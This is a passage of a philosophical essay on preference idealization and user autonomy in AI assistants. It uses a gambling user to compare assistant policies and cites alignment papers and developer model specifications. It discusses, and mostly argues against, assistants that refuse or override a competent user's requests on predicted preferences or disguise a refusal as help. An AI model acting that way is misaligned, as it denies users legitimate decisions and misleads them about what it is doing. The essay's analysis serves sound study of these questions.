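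In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for "reflective preferences", which emerge through continuing reflection and can't necessarily be stated on demand. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, and tested it for ten days with 15 people from a university. Eight people received occasional prompts as they watched. If someone disliked a gaming video after watching several, the extension might ask whether she wanted to avoid gaming videos. The other seven could also state preferences, but only on their own initiative.

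People who received prompts revised their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos they had said they wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the others. Barua and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because the sample was small. The extension also adjusted the feed more often for people who received prompts, and sometimes inserted videos directly, so reflection alone can't explain the difference.

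The prompts didn't significantly reduce the number of videos people saw of the kinds they had said they wanted to avoid. This matters because a person who doesn't endorse a desire often wants to be rid of something she keeps choosing. Participants also mostly stated preferences about topics, such as a band or a football competition, and seldom about how compulsively they watched. If Nora's betting app prompted her in the same way, she might spend ten days refining her preferences about which matches to bet on and never consider whether she wants to bet at all.

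## Can an AI honor autonomy by relying on actual preferences alone?

If a betting app asks Nora only about matches, her answers won't show whether she wants to bet at all. Her AI assistant could ask her that, and the argument for idealization implies that her answer matters. If the argument is right, an assistant that relied only on her actual preferences could fail to honor her autonomy, because those preferences don't settle whether she endorses her will or would keep it after reflecting on it.

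"Actual preferences alone" could mean just Nora's choices: tonight's request and perhaps her past bets. It could also mean everything she actually wants, including her attitudes toward her own desires and how she wants others to treat her.

The argument is strong against an assistant that considers only a person's choices. A woman who is glad to be a gambler and a woman who hates it can type the same request, and the assistant can't tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices. The model assumes the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[U(*c*)]). E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers its likely results, and β measures how reliably she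 picks the option with higher expected utility. If β is zero, she chooses at random.

Suppose Nora has bet on 27 of the last 30 Saturdays. The model implies that β times the difference in utility between betting and not betting is ln(27/3), or about 2.2. If β is 1, betting is worth 2.2 units more to her than not betting. But if β were −1, so that she tended to choose what she valued less, betting would be worth 2.2 units less, and the model would predict the same behavior. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which they can't learn from the choices themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations of behavior doesn't solve the problem. Nora might act against her preferences on Saturdays, even though it would be absurd to think that she always does.

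The argument is much weaker against an assistant that considers all of Nora's actual attitudes. If she still wants to be rid of her habit, that wish is one of her actual preferences, and the assistant can learn about it by asking her. On Frankfurt's account, the assistant never has to go beyond what she actually wants. On Christman's account, it might have to if she has no view about her betting, but it could tell her about the bookmaker's methods and see how she reacts. It needs to consider how she would react only when it can't ask her or she won't think about the question.

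An assistant that considers only choices may still honor one of the two values that Enoch distinguished. If it places every bet Nora requests, it gives her the last word, though it may leave her life at odds with her deep commitments. If it inferred from her 27 Saturdays that she wanted to bet and placed the next bet before she asked, it would deny her the last word too, because a pattern in her past behavior is not a decision about what to do.

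### Preferences and the good assistant

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, have long disagreed about what such systems should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six candidates: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. The list has no separate entry, between revealed and idealized preferences, for what she actually wants herself to want, the subject of Frankfurt's theory.

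Gabriel favored the last candidate, on which the AI does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society" (quoted by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues). Other proposals appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

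They also consider informed preferences only a partial solution. An AI could try to infer what a person would want with more information or after thinking harder, but this deals only with changes that come from learning or reasoning. People's values also drift, people sometimes change them on purpose, and addictive or oppressive surroundings can reshape them. If Nora has just come to enjoy betting more since spring, she is no better or worse informed than she was then, so the assistant can't use knowledge to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

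Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with anyone's preferences. A good assistant is never certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It recognizes that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. Developers already do this partly, because the people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves.

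This is an improvement, because what an assistant owes Nora plausibly depends on its role as well as her state of mind, as it did for Bob's doctor. But the ideal doesn't determine what the assistant should do tonight. If betting is a hard choice, a good assistant informs her and lets her decide, but if her request conflicts with her values, her values may come first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society must work out the standards for assistants collectively, and people are likely to disagree about cases like this.

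*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that idealizing preferences brings in judgments from outside them. To correct a person's preferences for bias, somebody must first decide what counts as full information, or which conditions distort a choice. A theory of preferences can't answer these questions, so the answers come from somebody's view of human flourishing and authenticity. For example, Nora's verdict on betting kept reversing as she learned more, and somebody had to decide where to stop. The paper extends the objection to preferences about one's own preferences. This seems less fair, since Nora's wish to be rid of her habit is her own attitude, though somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it.

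A person's preferences may also be inconsistent. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) criticizes social scientists for treating preferences as fixed, or even identifying them with choices. Such theories define an agent as someone with consistent preferences, so they cannot easily account for the autonomy of someone whose preferences conflict. Nora, who both wants to bet and wants not to, is the sort of person whose autonomy an assistant has to consider.

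### Serving a person's reflective preferences

A more direct response to the argument is to build AI that serves people's reflective preferences. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) discuss this as one way to protect people from persuasive language models. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons she can examine, so she can endorse her new belief as her own. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how she decides, and she feels "played" if she finds out. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI might ideally help people reach judgments that further reflection would not change.

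This approach could also fix a familiar problem with systems that companies reward for holding people's attention. Jones and Bergen cite a 2023 study by Khambatta and colleagues, who trained some article recommenders on the preferences users said they had and others on the preferences users said they would ideally have. People engaged less with recommendations based on their ideal preferences but felt they had spent their time better. Jones and Bergen also suggest asking people to judge an AI's help after a delay. For example, a system might recommend one of three articles, and the user would read all three before rating how well the system had respected her preferences.

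However, they warn that an AI might encourage people to do things they don't want to do because it predicts they will benefit in the long run. This reduces people's immediate autonomy. Data about reflective preferences are also sparse and noisy, so an AI that followed a "lossy representation" of what someone would want on reflection could cause the loss of autonomy its designers meant to prevent.

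Other researchers think the main problem is that AI changes what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, and they place Frankfurt's higher-order preferences among the commitments. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if it doesn't put her wants into serious conflict with her values, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or change her preferences too much or too fast. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her options.

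They also require *reflective endorsement*, meaning that the AI may act only in ways that keep the person's dissatisfaction, when she looks back, within a set tolerance. D(τ; θ_T) measures this dissatisfaction, where τ is everything that happens between time 0 and time T, and θ_T is her preferences at time T. The actual later Nora makes the judgment, not an imagined wiser one, although the assistant has to predict her judgment before it acts.

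An AI could pass this test by making the later Nora easy to please, as Fichte's education would teach his pupils to agree with it. The limit on influence guards against this. It compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI, and caps the difference both at each moment and in total. But the cap applies whether or not the person wanted the change. If Nora asked the assistant to help her lose her taste for betting and it succeeded, the change would count as much toward the cap as if the assistant had secretly steered her to the same result. Ashton and Franklin's complaint about ignoring whether a user welcomes a change applies here too.

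People can also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such attitudes "preference-change preferences". Nora might welcome losing interest in betting after a frank conversation about what it costs her, but object to losing it through subliminal messages. If she were unaware of the messages, she couldn't correctly understand why her preference had changed.

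Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may preserve the harm. An AI might then have to intervene to protect the person's agency. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that somebody must decide which changes count as improvements. Nora's betting may or may not be an addiction, so whether an AI should intervene in her case would depend mostly on that decision.

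Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but recognize that this could easily become paternalistic. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. They think people who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

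This is the most useful of these proposals for Nora, because she can actually authorize help. Her authorization gives her assistant a reason to put one of her attitudes ahead of another without imagining a hypothetical Nora. It is less clear what the assistant should do if she authorized help in spring and wants to withdraw that authorization five minutes before kick-off.

### What developers tell their models

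*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's current approach to Claude's character, lists five things that Claude should consider when a user asks for help: her immediate desires, her deeper goals, the unstated standards a response should meet, her autonomy and her wellbeing. It describes autonomy as the user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". This right is close to sovereignty in Feinberg's sense, and it doesn't depend on whether she endorses her desires. If she wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way.

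Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and their discussion of wellbeing defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. This exception depends on something she actually said, even though the general standard concerns what she would endorse. What Nora said in spring might similarly give Claude a reason to mention her resolution.

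Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They don't say that a request counts only if the user would endorse it on reflection. But they also want Claude to balance autonomy and wellbeing, and they call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". Careful readers of the document could therefore disagree about Nora's bet.

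OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) includes the aim of maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI pursues this partly by ranking instructions. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by rules it can adjust, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and default guidelines. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one. OpenAI prefers to write its rules as guidelines where it can, partly to avoid paternalism. A model can set a guideline aside because of context or a user's history.

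Under this ranking, Nora's request tonight would override an instruction she gave in spring, much as Ronald Dworkin thought a new competent decision cancels an earlier one. If she had told the assistant to place no more than one bet a month, she could cancel that limit by asking for a second bet. This is odd, because a developer who built the same limit into an app could make it binding, since developers outrank users. Her earlier statement might still matter, however. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants models to lean toward treating the earlier context as relevant, with some allowance for how much time has passed.

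OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize later changes. The most relevant to Nora came in September 2025, when OpenAI added principles for AI agents that act in the world. OpenAI compares such an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope. The agent may take only the actions, and run up only the costs, that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. An assistant that followed this principle would need more than Nora's betting history before it spent her money.

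The companies also treat reliance differently. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages models from fostering emotional reliance, and made it one of the fixed rules that users can't override. Askell and colleagues instead ask whether the person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance. OpenAI's rule requires less speculation about a particular user, but gives her less say in how the model treats her reliance.

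Models don't always follow the intentions stated in these documents. OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Edelman and colleagues object to stating values in ordinary text without an account of what values are, because a model then has to work out what vague principles mean in new situations. "Autonomy" is a fair example. Askell and colleagues use it for a right to decide, whereas OpenAI mentions it together with a user's ability to customize a tool.

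### Five ways to handle Nora's request

Suppose Nora told her assistant in spring that she wanted to stop betting. She also told it to place no more than one bet a month until she managed to stop. She has already made this month's bet, and tonight she asks for another. The table sets out five policies the assistant could follow. "Non-alienation" is used here in Enoch's sense, not Christman's.

| Policy | What the assistant consults | Does it idealize? | Which value does it serve? |
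| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | Tonight's request | No | Sovereignty |
| Act on her recorded wish to quit | What she said in spring | No, it selects an attitude that may be out of date | Non-alienation, if she still has the wish |
| Remind her and ask | Her request, her earlier statements and her answer | No, she does the reflecting herself | Both |
| Enforce the limit she set | Her earlier instruction | No, it selects an earlier decision | Non-alienation, and her authority over her own future |
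| Act on a predicted reflective self | A model of what she would conclude | Yes | Non-alienation, if the prediction is right |

Obeying is the right policy for someone who has never expressed doubt about her betting. It fails Nora if her wish to quit was a deep commitment that she still holds. It also isn't neutral, because an assistant that places a bet in response to one sentence removes the small delays that might have given her time to think.

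If the assistant refuses the bet because of her recorded wish, it relies on an attitude she really had. But the record would look the same in December even if she had given up on quitting by then. The assistant could look for other signs that she still cares about quitting, but even if it found them, it would be overruling a competent adult who had asked for something else. And if anything she says about her resolutions can later give the assistant grounds to refuse her requests, she has a good reason to stop telling it about them.

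Reminding Nora of her resolution and asking whether she still wants the bet leaves the decision with her and gives her deeper commitments a chance to influence it. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after researchers prompted them to think about trade-offs. Nora's urge to bet may still shape her answer, especially just before kick-off. The wording of the reminder matters too, since the assistant could mention her resolution neutrally or recite her losses until she feels ashamed.

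Developers can also influence Nora by choosing when the assistant asks. Edelman and colleagues point out that choosing which questions to ask already requires some idea of what a person might value. An assistant that reminds her of a resolution to quit, but wouldn't remind her of one to join in her friends' bets, probably reflects its developers' view of gambling. Even a fair reminder becomes nagging if she gets it every Saturday for months. The assistant could reduce both problems by asking Nora, at a calm moment, which resolutions she wants it to mention and how often.

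Enforcing Nora's limit is harder to judge. It was a decision rather than just a wish, and she made it with evenings like this one in mind. This fits Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of consented guidance. But Nora is as competent tonight as she was in spring. Priya's directive was easier to defend because most people expected such directives to take effect only after a patient had lost capacity.

A delay is a reasonable compromise. If Nora had agreed that changes to her limit would take effect the next day, as in the phone experiment, the assistant could decline tonight's bet and lift the limit tomorrow. She would still decide whether to have a limit, but not whether the assistant places tonight's bet. The delay would still fail her if something unforeseen came up, such as a final she was watching with her dying father. But she could place the bet herself on the bookmaker's website, which makes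 the assistant's refusal much easier to justify than forcing treatment on a patient.

Of the five policies, only acting on a predicted reflective self would overrule Nora because of an opinion she has never expressed. Even a fairly accurate predictor would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 people ask for a bet, and 20 of them would disown the request on reflection. If the predictor classifies 85% of each group correctly, it will flag 17 of the 20, but also 12 of the other 80. An assistant that refused all 29 would overrule 12 people who would have stood by their requests, or 41% of those it refused.

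If the assistant instead asked those 29 people whether they were sure, the same 12 mistakes would each delay someone by a few seconds. A prediction is therefore much safer as a reason to ask than as a reason to refuse. Asking also lets Nora correct the assistant. If it treats its model of her as decisive, it can dismiss her protest as something else she would take back after thinking it over.

The best of these policies for tonight is to remind Nora and ask her, or to apply a limit with a delay if she agreed to one. Both rely only on her actual attitudes and decisions, as long as these include her answer when the assistant asks. Neither would satisfy Christman if Nora never learned how her habit developed, but the assistant can also tell her what it knows about that.

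### When Nora says no

Suppose the assistant offers to lock Nora's betting account for a month, and she says no. According to the first two steps of the argument, her refusal deserves respect only if she endorses it or would stand by it after reflection. If the assistant predicted that she would accept the lock after a day's thought, it could lock the account and say it was respecting her autonomy.

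If Nora's "no" counts only when the assistant expects her to stand by it, her right to refuse gives her very little protection. People mostly need such a right when somebody else thinks they are refusing unwisely, but hers would protect her only from things the assistant already believes she would reject. Better predictions would reduce mistakes, but her refusal would still have no force without the assistant's agreement. Requiring her actual endorsement instead would help only a little, since anyone who wanted to override her could question whether she really endorsed her refusal.

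The assistant might instead accept Nora's refusals as given and use what it knows about her goals and values only to interpret her requests. Two rules in the companies' documents similarly make it easier to get a model to hold back than to act, though neither concerns whether a person would stand by her refusal. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behavior than about instructions to behave more conservatively. In their example, a user's message contains text that claims to come from the business deploying Claude and tells it not to curse. Claude can comply without checking where the text came from, because it would stop cursing if the user asked. OpenAI wants a model to default to inaction when two of its fixed rules conflict.

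There are good reasons for this asymmetry. Requests usually leave a lot unsaid. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, an assistant has to consider what the person is trying to achieve. A refusal usually leaves fewer details to fill in. Nora can also accept the account lock tomorrow if she regrets refusing it tonight, but she can't recover a losing stake. And as Groll noted about Bob, a right to refuse something doesn't give a person a right to demand it.

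The proposal needs refining, because people can phrase the same wish as a request or a refusal. In spring, Nora might have said "don't let me bet". If refusals were permanent, this one would override tonight's request and she could never change her mind, so a refusal should stand only until she withdraws it. She could also phrase tonight's request as "don't block my bet", so the assistant should consider whether it would be doing something to her or declining to do something for her. Locking her account would interfere with what she can do herself, while declining to place a bet would not. Declining might still be disrespectful if the assistant did it because it thought she was a poor judge of her own life, as Eleanor thought of her employees.

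The assistant has to interpret refusals to some extent. If Nora rejects the lock because she thinks it is permanent, the assistant should tell her that it lasts a month and ask again. If she still says no, the assistant should accept her refusal. It can try to find out what she is refusing without considering whether a more thoughtful Nora would refuse it.

The AI also needs to interpret requests carefully. It may have to work out which match Nora means and how much she wants to stake. But if it decides she is really asking for relief from boredom and suggests a walk, it is turning her down while pretending to help. If it won't place the bet, it should tell her so.

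Inaction can sometimes do more harm than action. Suppose the assistant normally pays Nora's bills, and she tells it not to pay this month's rent because she wants the money for betting. If it accepts her refusal, it should warn her that she may lose her home and then leave the rent unpaid. This is a hard result, and she may well regret her decision, but the alternative is an assistant that spends a competent adult's money against her instructions because it expects her to be grateful later. The answer would be different if she were delirious and didn't understand what she was refusing, or if the money belonged to her sister.

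Nora might also tell the assistant to stop reminding her about her resolution. It could ask whether she means tonight or for good, and explain how to turn the reminders back on. But if it also takes this refusal at face value, it has to give up the policy that best served both her deep commitments and her right to decide. It may then have to place bets for her every Saturday without mentioning her resolution, even though she still wants to quit.
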